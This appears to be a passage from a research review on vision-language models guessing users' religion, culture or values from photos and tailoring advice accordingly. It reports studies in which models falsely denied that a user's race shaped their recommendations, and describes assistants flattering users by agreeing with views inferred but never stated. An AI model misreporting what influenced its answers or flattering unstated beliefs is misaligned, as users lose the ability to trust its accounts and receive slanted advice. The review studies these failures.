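The researchers tested three LLaVA models on ten countries, which gives 30 comparisons. Replacing the country's name with pictures raised the average score in 18 of them, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 4. No average changed by more than 0.03. Changes on single topics were larger and went in both directions. With pictures of China, the smallest model's score rose by 44% on social values and fell by 31% on questions about gender and sexuality. When the pictures showed families, the largest model's fit on family questions improved by about 11% for richer countries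 and 7% for poorer ones, while the smallest model's fit got worse.

The test was easy because the researchers chose images with strong cultural cues and kept only those whose country LLaVA could identify. A picture of an ordinary living room would probably be less informative. The models are from 2024 and are now very old. The comparison also didn't include a condition with no country specified, so it shows that a recognizable picture works about as well as a country's name, but not whether either improves on the model's default answer.

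*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) kept the country's name but showed the possible answers as pictures. It used pairs of images for 224 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether having children is a duty to society. The two images in a pair share a scene and differ mainly in the detail that conveys the answer. Given a country and a question, a model had to choose the option closer to that country's average response.

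Across six models and 13 countries, accuracy was 72.8% when the answer options were in words and 62.6% when they were in pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Misread pictures explain only part of the drop. On questions where a model correctly identified which image showed which answer, average accuracy was still 64.9% with pictures, compared with 72.6% with words. The gap ranged from about 2 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 11 for Mistral 3.2.

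*ValueGround* names the country in the prompt and uses pictures only to show possible answers, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer a user's culture or values. Its results are more relevant to the third step in the care-home example, which is estimating a group's values. Even when the country and the options were given in words, these models chose the wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

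### Beards and worn clothes

The studies described so far varied the setting or the options. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) changed one feature of a person at a time. The researchers generated 500 faces of different ages, body types, genders and ethnicities, then made about 50 edited versions of each with, for example, a beard, glasses, a tattoo or different clothes. After they removed unclear edits, 15,726 images remained.

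Six open models judged each image on 25 pairs of opposites, such as wealthy/poor and honest/fraudulent. Each model answered each question 12 times, with the options in varying order. If a model chose "wealthy" 6 times for the original face and 9 times for the edited one, the shift is 9/12 − 6/12 = +0.25.

Clothing had the largest effects. Averaged over all 25 judgments, business clothes raised the favorable share by 0.09 for thin people and 0.17 for obese people, while worn clothes lowered it by 0.18 for thin people and 0.14 for obese people. The clothing pictures showed the whole body and the originals only head and shoulders, so the framing may account for some of the shift, but not for the opposite effects of business and worn clothes. Facial hair raised the favorable share by about 0.04, and makeup and glasses raised it slightly less. Hair color made almost no difference.

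The edits mostly changed judgments of style and status. Across all the edits, the average shift was about +0.24 for "stylish" and +0.11 for "wealthy," but close to zero for "honest," "loyal" and "trustworthy." When Kolli and colleagues ignored direction, so that opposite shifts could not cancel out, judgments of interpersonal traits such as honesty still moved no more than half as much as judgments of appearance and status.

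None of the 25 judgments was about religion or family duty, and being loyal is a character trait, not a belief that loyalty matters. The results are still relevant to values, because a guess about wealth can lead to a guess about beliefs. In the experiments by Howard and colleagues, Gemma 3 attributed different moral values to the same man when the picture showed a richer home.

### Refusing to answer

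A model can also decline to attribute values. Howard and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, which refused 98.4% of those about nationality, 90.6% of those about religion and 99.5% of those about income. One reply was "I cannot determine a person's moral values based on their appearance." The model could recognize the religious setting 85% of the time, so an inability to tell a mosque from a church doesn't explain its refusals.

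The researchers think models may do better to refuse when an answer would stereotype someone. They used surveys to diagnose how models treat groups, and they warn that even if a model's answers match the survey results, that doesn't justify judging an individual.

Refusals can be uneven, however. InternVL3 refused 65% of the prompts about political values but almost none about moral or ethical ones. It refused the political prompts more often for pictures set in churches (72%) than for those set in Hindu temples (52%).

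The wording of a prompt can also affect how often a model refuses. InternVL3's refusal rate for national settings fell from 27% to 2% when the prompt told it to imagine being the person in the picture. A smaller version of Gemma 4 answered the forced-choice questions in *StylisticBias*, including whether a stranger was trustworthy.

Training a model to refuse may also leave its associations in place. In the few cases where Gemma 4 31B did answer, it listed filial piety and harmony for a person in China, and honor, modesty and respect for elders for a person in Morocco. These prompts asked for the person's values outright, so they are easy to recognize and refuse. If a user asks whether a parent should move in, without mentioning values, the same model might answer and let a crucifix in the picture influence its advice.

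## How a guessed identity changes the answer

An assistant could attribute values to everyone it sees in photos and still give every user the same advice. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether it would. Such a test would involve giving an assistant photos of users' own surroundings and measuring how its advice on value-laden questions changes.

A few studies come close to measuring how a guessed identity changes the answer. Yadav and colleagues put pictures before survey questions, but they told the models to guess the country. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) describes a test with pictures from 16 countries. The model must connect a harmless-looking request with a picture showing that it would break a local norm. But those are the norms of the place, which a visitor may not share. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a model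 inferred traits such as religion and politics from people's photos, calendars, contacts and locations. Photos came up in 15.1% of its explanations and location in 36.3%. The experiment measured the inferences, not any advice based on them.

The best evidence on how a guessed identity changes answers comes from text cues, such as profiles, names and hobbies. It may not carry over well to photos, because models respond differently even to different text cues for the same group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) recorded how answers to requests for health, salary and legal advice shifted when a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label signaled that the user was Black or White.

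The kind of cue mattered more than the race it signaled. The shifts in answers correlated at about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signaled different races, but at only about 0.66 when different kinds of cue signaled the same race. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* that six kinds of cue mostly had similar effects, but still differed enough to change conclusions about bias.

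A crucifix in a photo is another kind of cue. The text experiments can show that a presumed identity sometimes changes an answer, and how, but their percentages probably don't apply to photos.

### Profiles and group averages

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured how a demographic profile affects a model's answers about values. They gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status of each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models answered 55 of the survey's questions for each person, and the researchers compared these answers with the person's own. The models also answered with no profile, as a baseline.

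One measure, fit, is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and each person's, averaged across people. GPT-5.1 scored 0.584 without a profile and 0.613 with one. The first figure is high for a model given no information about the user. Some of that correlation may arise because people agree on many questions and because some questions run from 1 to 4 while others run from 1 to 10.

The other measure concerns homogenization, which means making answers for different members of a group more alike than the members are. The researchers defined a group's center as its median answer to each question. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom

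‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖,

where m is the model's answers, h the person's own answers and c the center. The bars stand for distance across all 55 questions. With just one question, if the center is 2, the person answers 5 and the model answers 3, then the model is closer to the center and the person counts toward the rate.

The rate was 80.8% for GPT-5.1 with profiles and about 50% for a human baseline, which used answers from another member of the same group in place of the model's.

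| | Fit, no profile | Fit, profile | Homogenization rate, profile (%) | Homogenization rate, dialogue (%) | Group differences, profile (survey = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2 | 71.7 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8 | 40.0 | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3 | 43.8 | 1.03 |
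| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4 | 46.7 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0 | 19.5 | 0.52 |

Profiles improved the fit for five of the seven models. The fit got worse for Qwen2.5-7B, but its answers were still closer to the center for 69.4% of people.

### Sensible caution or stereotyping?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models replace individuals with group prototypes. But a model given only six facts about someone should lean toward the group average, because it has little other information about that person.

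Suppose people's answers vary around their group's average with standard deviation σ. A model that always gives the average has a mean squared error of σ². A model that answers like a randomly chosen member of the group has a mean squared error of 2σ², because its answers vary as much as the users' do, so its typical error is about 1.41 times as large. Yet the more accurate model would have a homogenization rate of nearly 100%, compared with 50%, the human baseline, for the other. So a rate of 80.8% isn't enough to show that GPT-5.1 did anything wrong.

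The spread of the answers supports the same conclusion. Within each group, the standard deviation of GPT-5.1's answers was 0.55 times that of people's answers. For the best possible predictor, this ratio equals the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers. If the profile explained 10% of the variance within a group, the ideal ratio would be √0.10 ≈ 0.32. A ratio of 0.55 would be right only if the profile explained about 30%, which seems unlikely given how little country alone explains. By this rough standard, GPT-5.1's answers varied too much, although some of that variation may be random.

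Exaggerated differences between groups are harder to defend. The last column of the table shows the distance between groups in the model's answers divided by the distance in the survey. If two age groups average 3.0 and 3.5 on a question and a model's answers average 3.0 and 3.7, the ratio is 1.4. A model that estimated every group's average correctly would score 1. Five of the seven models scored above 1, though Llama-3.1-70B only barely did. GPT-5.1 scored 0.95. The evidence for stereotyping is therefore fairly strong for four of the models and weak for GPT-5.1, the most capable model tested.

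A model can exaggerate differences between groups even if its estimates for each group are accurate. Suppose 65% of Catholics and 45% of other people think a parent should move in. An assistant that always assumes the most likely view would assume this one for every Catholic and for nobody else, which turns a gap of 20 points into one of 100. Better data could correct inaccurate estimates, but it wouldn't remove this exaggeration, which comes from reducing a probability to a single answer.

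### Replacing the profile with a conversation

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments. The homogenization rate fell for every model, to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. The researchers suggest that a short label triggers a group prototype, which the details in a conversation override.

However, GPT-5.1's fit also fell, from 0.584 with no information to 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment ones. Its answers had moved away from the group's center without moving closer to the person. This isn't surprising, because another AI model played the user and built the conversations from the demographic profile. Any further details were invented, so they couldn't reveal what the real respondent valued. When the researchers repeated the test with 80 real conversations, three of four models again moved away from the center,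 but this test did not measure fit.

GPT-5.1's rate also fell as conversations got longer. In a smaller test with 200 people, it was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell only slightly, from 77.3% to 72.9%. A user who sends a photo and asks one or two questions is still at the stage where GPT-5.1 responded to a conversation much as it did to a label.

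### When the user corrects the guess

A user could try to prevent a wrong guess by stating who they are, but this doesn't always work, as the example of the man who discussed clothing design showed. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that such conflicts between a user's stated gender and a stereotype also affected the answers of one of their three models, Gemma 2, which mentioned the stereotypical gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

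Asking a model what it has assumed about a user would reveal little. When users had not stated an identity, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers to questions like "What is my race?" But when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama 3.1 wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

The researchers could mostly correct the models by pushing their activations toward the identity the user had stated. When the user hadn't stated one, they pushed toward "no information" instead, but the stereotyped group generally appeared even more often in answers to indirect requests like the one about the festival. It may therefore be easier to correct an assistant's wrong guess than to stop it from guessing.

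If photos work the same way, a user who writes "we're not religious, the crucifix is my mother's" might still get advice that assumes some religious feeling. The models in this study were small and are now old, so a current assistant may well handle such a clear correction properly.

### Recommendations that follow race

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked seven models to recommend universities and neighborhoods. They generated about 120,000 requests that either stated the user's race, only hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, or gave no indication of it. They then used US government data to calculate what share of each recommended place's population belonged to the user's race.

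Recommendations shifted toward the user's race most strongly when the user stated it, and less when the user only mentioned an associated organization or activity. Dialect had little effect. Requests with no cues about race got roughly the same recommendations as requests from users who revealed they were White, so the default answer wasn't neutral.

The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the neighborhoods recommended to Black users had an average Black population of 36.5% when the model answered yes and 17.1% when it answered no. Without any cue to race, the figure was 12.5%, so some of the denials were wrong. Every model made some false denials for non-White users. When the request only hinted at race, models acknowledged its influence at most 7.7% of the time.

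A model that falsely denies using a guessed identity may not be lying, since it may have no reliable record of what shaped its previous answer. In either case, the user can't find out whether the guess affected the answer by asking the model.

A name can have a similar effect. An assistant may see it in the user's account or on an envelope in a photo. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that names lead models to presume a culture when users ask for suggestions, more strongly for some cultures than for others. A name is arguably weaker evidence than a crucifix on the wall, because people usually get their names from their parents and may have taken their surnames through marriage.

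### Smaller effects in real conversations

Most of these experiments used cues that researchers chose because they were stereotypical. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) instead used more than 34,000 real conversations from people who had reported their age, religion, ethnicity and other traits. After each conversation, they had three models answer questions about benefits, medical care, law, politics and salaries.

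The differences between groups were tiny. Where they were statistically significant, the two most different groups got different answers to fewer than 1.5 of every 50 questions on average, and to about 2.5 at most. Recommended salaries differed between groups by about $360 on average, though two individual conversations could lead to salaries up to $20,000 apart. The content of people's conversations predicted the answers much better than their group did.

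The models also guessed poorly. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, did slightly worse at identifying users' religion than a rule that always picks the most common category.

This is the best evidence that identity matters less in ordinary use than the other experiments suggest, but it has two limits here. A photo of a room with a crucifix and a framed Virgin Mary hints at religion much more strongly than most chats do. The models also had to answer with yes, no or a single number, so the test couldn't detect changes in tone or in which options a reply mentions.

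A crucifix might slant a reply through word associations alone, which would also fit the importance of topic. If so, two users with the same photo would get the same slant whatever their religion, and comparing average answers for Catholics and atheists would not reveal that slant.

### How an old photo can affect a new answer

A guess does more harm if the assistant keeps it. Oh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models*, describe an assistant with a memory as a function,

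y = f(c, x, p),

where x is a new image, p is the user's prompt, c is the history of earlier images and conversations, and y is the response. In their example, a model that sees a man in a black suit should recognize him as the brother the user has mentioned before. In the same way, a user might send a photo of a school leaflet months after the living-room photo and ask about sex education. The leaflet is x, but the crucifix is still in c.

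An assistant's memory doesn't require guesses about a user's values. Oh and colleagues built their training conversations around checkable facts, such as places and dates, and deliberately left out preferences and habits. They included similar-looking images as decoys and penalized the model for using details from the decoys.

Other designs store conclusions drawn from the images. *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to turn a series of pictures into a "rich personal database" about someone, for answering later questions. If such a database lists "Catholic" without a source, a model that reads it later can't distinguish something the user said from an earlier model's guess based on a picture. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports a related failure.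 A model looking for a particular bracelet retrieved the entry for a different one, relied only on that entry's written description, and wrongly concluded that the two matched.

A wrong guess may last longer as a written note than as an impression from an old photo. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced 23 models to people, pets and objects, then asked questions that required recognizing them or knowing what they liked. Average accuracy was 63.8% when the introduction was in words and 57.8% when it was in pictures. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, accuracy fell to 57.9% and 52.6%, respectively. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably forget less.

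Google has acknowledged the problem in its own assistant, Gemini. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes how the system searches a user's data for details relevant to a request, such as past restaurant bookings. According to MediaPost, Google uses the term "tunnel vision" for relying too heavily on a personal inference where it isn't appropriate. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when they may be there only because their son plays. MediaPost reports that the user can then correct Gemini and it will remember.

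If an assistant wrongly suggests golf resorts, the user can see the mistake and correct it, but a reply that leaves out care homes doesn't reveal any assumption about religion. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, users can view and delete the facts on their "Remember list," but these are facts they expressly asked Google Photos to save. A guess that a model makes from the photos may never appear there.

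Storing a guess also changes how errors are distributed among users. In the earlier calculation, the user belonged to the guessed group with probability 0.56, so 44% of these guesses are wrong. If an assistant made a fresh guess from a different photo for each of ten questions, and the errors were independent, users would get an average of 4.4 answers based on the wrong group. If it guessed once and stored the result, the average would be the same, but 44% of users would get ten answers based on the wrong group and the rest would get none.

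Accurate notes don't necessarily prevent homogenization either. When Zhong and colleagues added statements such as "this user strongly values family" to a person's profile, based on that person's own survey answers, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suspect the statements acted as further cues to the person's group, but they tested only one model and consider the result preliminary. It's also unclear whether GPT-5.1's answers suited individuals better, because the study didn't measure fit.

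### Four ways an answer can change

An altered answer may differ in its examples, its tone, the options it offers or its moral verdict. These invented replies show what each change could look like when the user asks whether the mother should move in:

| What changes | Without a guess | After a guess that the user is a devout Catholic |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "A neighbor could look in on weekdays." | "Someone from your parish could look in on weekdays." |
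| Tone | "This is a big decision, so take your time." | "What a gift it would be to have her close." |
| Options | Moving in, paid help in her own home, sheltered housing, a care home | Moving in, paid help in her own home |
| Moral verdict | "Neither choice would be wrong." | "You owe it to her to take her in." |

A wrong example usually does the least damage. A user who has no parish will notice the mistake and can think of a neighbor instead. The example may still be irritating or intrusive, especially if the user never mentioned religion.

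Differences in tone are harder to dismiss. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the quality of advice depends on phrasing and tone as well as on the recommendation. Kantharuban and colleagues found that models worded their reasons differently. When users stated their race, models recommended "tight-knit" and "traditional" communities to Hispanic and Asian users. If an assistant calls having the mother close a gift, it makes the care home sound like a refusal of that gift, even though it doesn't tell the user what to do.

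Leaving out an option is probably the most serious change, because the user can't tell from the reply that anything is missing. The user can argue with "you owe it to her," but may never learn that sheltered housing exists. The neighborhood experiment gives an idea of how much a model can leave out. When users said they were Black, the neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained just 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities studied. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro was over 50%, so such narrowing isn't inevitable.

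The survey experiment by Zhong and colleagues comes closest to testing moral verdicts, since a model has to take a position to answer a question about duty. But the models answered on a person's behalf. An assistant might correctly predict that a user feels a duty to take in a parent and still advise against it, for example because the user's health is poor.

### Agreement with views the user never stated

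An assistant usually flatters users by agreeing with something they have said, but one that guesses their values can flatter them before they express a view. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues cite an earlier finding that older users' conversations led to more conservative answers to political questions, even though the conversations didn't state the users' ages. Their own results suggest that such differences are small on average. The differences might be larger when a photo contains strong cues, but nobody seems to have measured this.

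Users can easily mistake this kind of agreement for independent advice. Suppose the user already leans toward taking the mother in, mostly out of guilt, and wants a second opinion. The assistant guesses from the crucifix that the user believes in family care, and recommends it. The user now seems to have two opinions in favor, but the assistant based its recommendation only on a guess about what the user believes. If the user leans toward a care home, the same reply presents other people's beliefs as advice, and may make the user feel guilty about a choice that suits both the user and the mother.

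When an assistant has memory, a wrong guess can later seem confirmed. If the guess leads it to cover only moving in and paid help, the user might then ask where to put grab rails in the spare bathroom. The assistant could take this as evidence that the user wants the mother at home, and save that conclusion, even though the user was choosing from a list that the guess had already shortened.

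## What users gain from culturally adapted answers

An assistant that ignores the crucifix when answering the question about the care home still has to choose which options to list first, whether to mention siblings, and how much weight to give the user's own tiredness. Even telling the user "Only you can decide what's right for you" takes a position, because in some families the decision would belong to the mother, the eldest son or everyone together.

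The strongest argument for adaptation is that default answers may suit some users better than others. They reflect the text a model learned from and the preferences of the people who helped train it, and neither represents the world evenly. If the default suits users in Helsinki better than users in Amman, an assistant that declines to guess their values still treats them unequally. A photo might let the assistant correct the imbalance without the user having to ask.

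The argument for culturally adapted answers works only if default answers are closer to some populations' values than to others'. Adaptation must also bring the answer closer to what the user cares about, which is harder to show.

### The lean of default answers

The best-known measurement is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and respect for authority. The answers place each model on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The distance between a model m and a country c is

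d = √((xₘ − x_c)² + (yₘ − y_c)²).

With no country mentioned, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Those models are now very old, but later studies found the same lean. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four from Chinese developers, were in the self-expression half. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also reports that US values persist in Chinese models. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), models chose between several legitimate ways of handling a decision and tended to pick those associated with Nordic and Germanic countries.

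A model's exact position is much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing only the tone of the prompt, for example from neutral to friendly, could move a model by up to 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question,

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where the top adds the variation from random sampling to the variation from rewording, and the bottom is the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 42% of cases. But if every model leans the same way, the spread between them is small and the ratio is high. A high ratio therefore shows that the test can't reliably tell models apart, which doesn't count against a lean they share. The friendly and combative tones also pushed the models, on average, further toward self-expression and secular values, so neutral wording wasn't creating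 the lean.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested advice rather than survey answers by giving three models ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. In one, the eldest child of ageing parents has a job offer abroad. Two AI judges scored how individualist the advice was on a scale from 1 to 5. It averaged 0.76 points above a benchmark based on the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), while the advice for Japan scored 0.43 points below the benchmark.

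However, the benchmark appears to be faulty. For the dilemma about ageing parents, the study uses a survey question labeled "obedience," but the question with that number is about whether men make better business executives than women. The survey's question about children's duty to provide long-term care would have matched far better. The study also uses confidence in the government to measure deference to authority. The sizes of the gaps and the exception for Japan therefore mean little.

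The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the benchmark. One judge rated the advice at about 4.6 out of 5 for supporting personal autonomy and 2.8 for orientation toward family. This is some evidence that the lean extends to advice, but in most of the dilemmas the person asking wants something that their family or community opposes, which encourages a reply that takes their side.

### What naming a country changes

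Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance by 35%, from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. For 29% of countries and territories, naming the place didn't help or made the match worse. So even correctly guessing that a user is Finnish could have made GPT-4o's answers less typical of Finland. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), Eren, Cook and colleagues found that software that searches for better prompts usually brought open models closer to a country than a handwritten instruction did.

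Current models have more information about national averages. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to predict what percentage of a population would choose each answer. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults," the models' predictions were an average of 0.49 to 0.62 units from each country's position on a differently scaled map. Placing every country at the center of the map would have given an average of 0.40, so the predictions for an unspecified population were well off center. Naming the country reduced the average distance by 61% to 71%, to between 0.15 and 0.24.

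Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The predictions were also somewhat out of date. The survey that best matched a model's predictions for a country was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

Predicting what Jordanians think is still a different task from answering a Jordanian. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the two on 101 survey questions. In one version, the prompt included "I am from" and the country's name. In another, it asked how someone from that country would answer. The researchers measured how much closer to the country's survey results each version brought the model, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the largest possible distance:

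| | Distance with no country named | Reduction after "I am from …" | Reduction when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.310 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.362 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

The distance could never reach zero on most questions, because the model gives one answer while a population gives several. Even so, GPT-5.4 clearly knew things about these countries that it didn't use when a user mentioned being from one. Its answers moved by 0.166 on average, but almost none of that movement brought them closer to the country's answers. The clearest gains were on religion, and the weakest results were on trust in institutions and on democracy.

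This evidence only partly supports the argument for adaptation. Models' default answers do lean toward some cultures' values, but in this test, telling the model where the user was from barely reduced the mismatch with that country's values. An assistant working from a photo would first have to guess the country correctly. All these studies also measure distance to a national average, which is a poor guide to any one person's values.

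### What adaptation achieves in therapy and health care

Therapists adapted their work to clients' cultures long before AI models existed, and researchers have tested these adaptations in many trials. A large share of the trials concern cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior. Therapists might adapt it by using a community's own metaphors for distress or setting goals that fit its religious beliefs.

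The most useful comparison is between a culturally adapted treatment and the same treatment without adaptation. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) pooled 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not European American. According to a summary by Black Health, a health information site, adapted treatments had a medium-sized advantage over unadapted versions, which usually means about half a standard deviation.

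Other comparisons provide less evidence about the effect of adaptation itself. *A two-way street*, an article on adapting mental health treatments, lists earlier meta-analyses that found effects between 0.21 and 0.46 standard deviations. Their comparison groups mixed unadapted therapy with placebos, waiting lists and usual care, and many of the studies were small.

*The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 randomized trials with 4,787 participants. Adapted therapy reduced anxiety by 0.86 standard deviations, but the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 1.66, or from almost no effect to a very large one. The benefit was not statistically significant for depression or post-traumatic stress. Twelve of the 16 trials compared adapted therapy with usual care or a waiting list, so the estimates include any benefit that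 ordinary therapy would also have produced. Wakif and colleagues report smaller effects after adjusting for publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results stay unpublished.

Some reviewers think the trials are too different to combine. *Neuroscientific Framework of Cognitive–Behavioral Interventions for Mental Health Across Diverse Cultural Populations* did not pool its studies, which used 47 different scales and reported effects from 0.29 to 2.4. Overall, adaptation probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

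It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from addressing values. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments*, a review of treatments for depression, found an effect of 0.72 standard deviations in favor of adapted treatment. But most of the adaptations were to language, context and the choice of therapist, and the content of the treatment changed less. An assistant could copy much of this without guessing the user's values, for example by writing in their language and suggesting services in their town.

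*Promising Directions*, a review of support for people with advanced cancer, compared studies by their depth of cultural adaptation. Surface adaptation covers features such as language and pictures, while deep adaptation addresses values and beliefs. Studies that used both did significantly better than surface-only studies on one outcome, quality of life, but not on the others. The same was true of studies that went beyond translation, compared with those that only translated. Addressing values may therefore add some benefit, but these comparisons are between different studies, and the review found some risk of publication bias.

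None of the benefits in this research appear to depend on guessing who the participants were. The anxiety trials, for instance, recruited people from particular communities, such as Syrian refugees and British Pakistanis, so the therapists knew their backgrounds from the start. The therapists could also notice when the adapted material didn't fit a particular person.

Material aimed at a group differs from material fitted to an individual. A leaflet about dementia care for Polish Catholics, with advice from a priest, gives every reader the same text. A therapist who learns that a Polish client stopped going to Mass years ago can leave the priest out. Adapted therapy combines both, since the manual is written for the group but the therapist listens to the client. The pooled results don't show how much each contributes. An answer based on a guess from a photo resembles the leaflet, even though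 it addresses the user as "you." Fitting it to the user would take information about that person, and the crucifix in the photo provides little.

### Describing pictures to blind users

People who can't see their own photos often want captions to include cultural detail. Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, surveyed 60 people with impaired vision about image captions. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated cultural information an average of 4.1 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance. They also tended to prefer short captions.

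The researchers tested how well models supply such detail on images from VizWiz, a collection of photos taken by blind people. They hired 165 people to find pictures related to their own cultures and kept those that at least two people had chosen, which left 324 images from 60 cultures. More than 96% of the annotators thought the original captions needed cultural detail added.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best models tested, wrote captions that people judged accurate more than 90% of the time, but the judges still preferred captions by humans who knew the culture. The judges were told to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend, so these are probably not blind users' own preferences. The models recognized matcha, kimchi and Indonesian puppets, but confused Jordanian banknotes with Egyptian ones, which is a practical problem for someone paying in cash.

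In a separate trial, an app for blind users described sambar, a South Indian lentil stew, as a soup with vegetables and possibly meat. Anyone who wanted to know what was in the bowl, not only a Hindu vegetarian, would need a better answer. A follow-up, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), found that about a third of the captions it examined from two leading open models were accurate but generic, omitting details such as the names of symbols or public figures.

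When Karamolegkou and colleagues prompted models for cultural detail, the models tended to add filler, such as a remark that a label was "hinting at the drink's cultural origin."

All of these benefits come from recognizing what is in the picture. If a blind user photographs the living room and asks what hangs above the sofa, "a crucifix and a framed print of the Virgin Mary" is a much better answer than "a cross and a picture of a woman." The assistant can give that answer without guessing whether the user prays. The survey asked only about captions, so its high ratings don't show that respondents would want advice fitted to their culture. If anything, hidden adaptation is riskier for blind users, who may photograph a rug to ask about it without knowing that the crucifix is also in the picture.

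### Showing instead of explaining

Photos can also help users who lack the words or confidence to explain their situation. Suppose a family has to move a household altar to make room for the mother's hospital bed, and the user doesn't know the English word for the altar. A photo lets the assistant recognize it and mention customs about where to place it. The assistant doesn't need to guess what the user believes, because the user can follow the customs or ignore them.

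*Capturing Food Culture for Adaptive AI* (Erol, Groves and colleagues, 2026) studied how people prefer to tell an AI about themselves. Fifteen participants from different parts of Europe described their food habits in writing, speech and pictures. Pictures had a preference score of 70% for the question about what was in their fridge, because taking a photo was easy and writing a list would have been tedious. For the question about places that had shaped how they eat, pictures scored only 11% and speech scored 63%, because participants found it more natural to talk about memories.

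Pictures also led, at 60%, on what mattered to people when choosing food, the question closest to values. But these pictures were mind maps that participants made themselves, so nobody had to infer their priorities from a photo of the kitchen. GPT-4 then summarized what each person had provided, and most participants recognized themselves in the summary. The study is small and concerns food, but it suggests that a photo saves effort mainly when the question is about what the photo shows.

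Defenders of guessing can reply that any alternative costs the user something. A person who asks about a care home late at night, after a bad fall, may not want to answer questions about religion and family first. A rough calculation shows how large that cost would have to be. Suppose an answer that fits the user's values is worth G more than the default, and one fitted to the wrong values is worth L less. With the earlier figure of 58% for a guess based on the crucifix, guessing is worth

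0.58 G − 0.42 L

on average. This is better than the default only if L is less than about 1.4 times G. If the user instead answers a question, at a cost of c in time and irritation, the result is worth G − c, assuming the reply then fits. Guessing beats asking only if

c > 0.42 (G + L).

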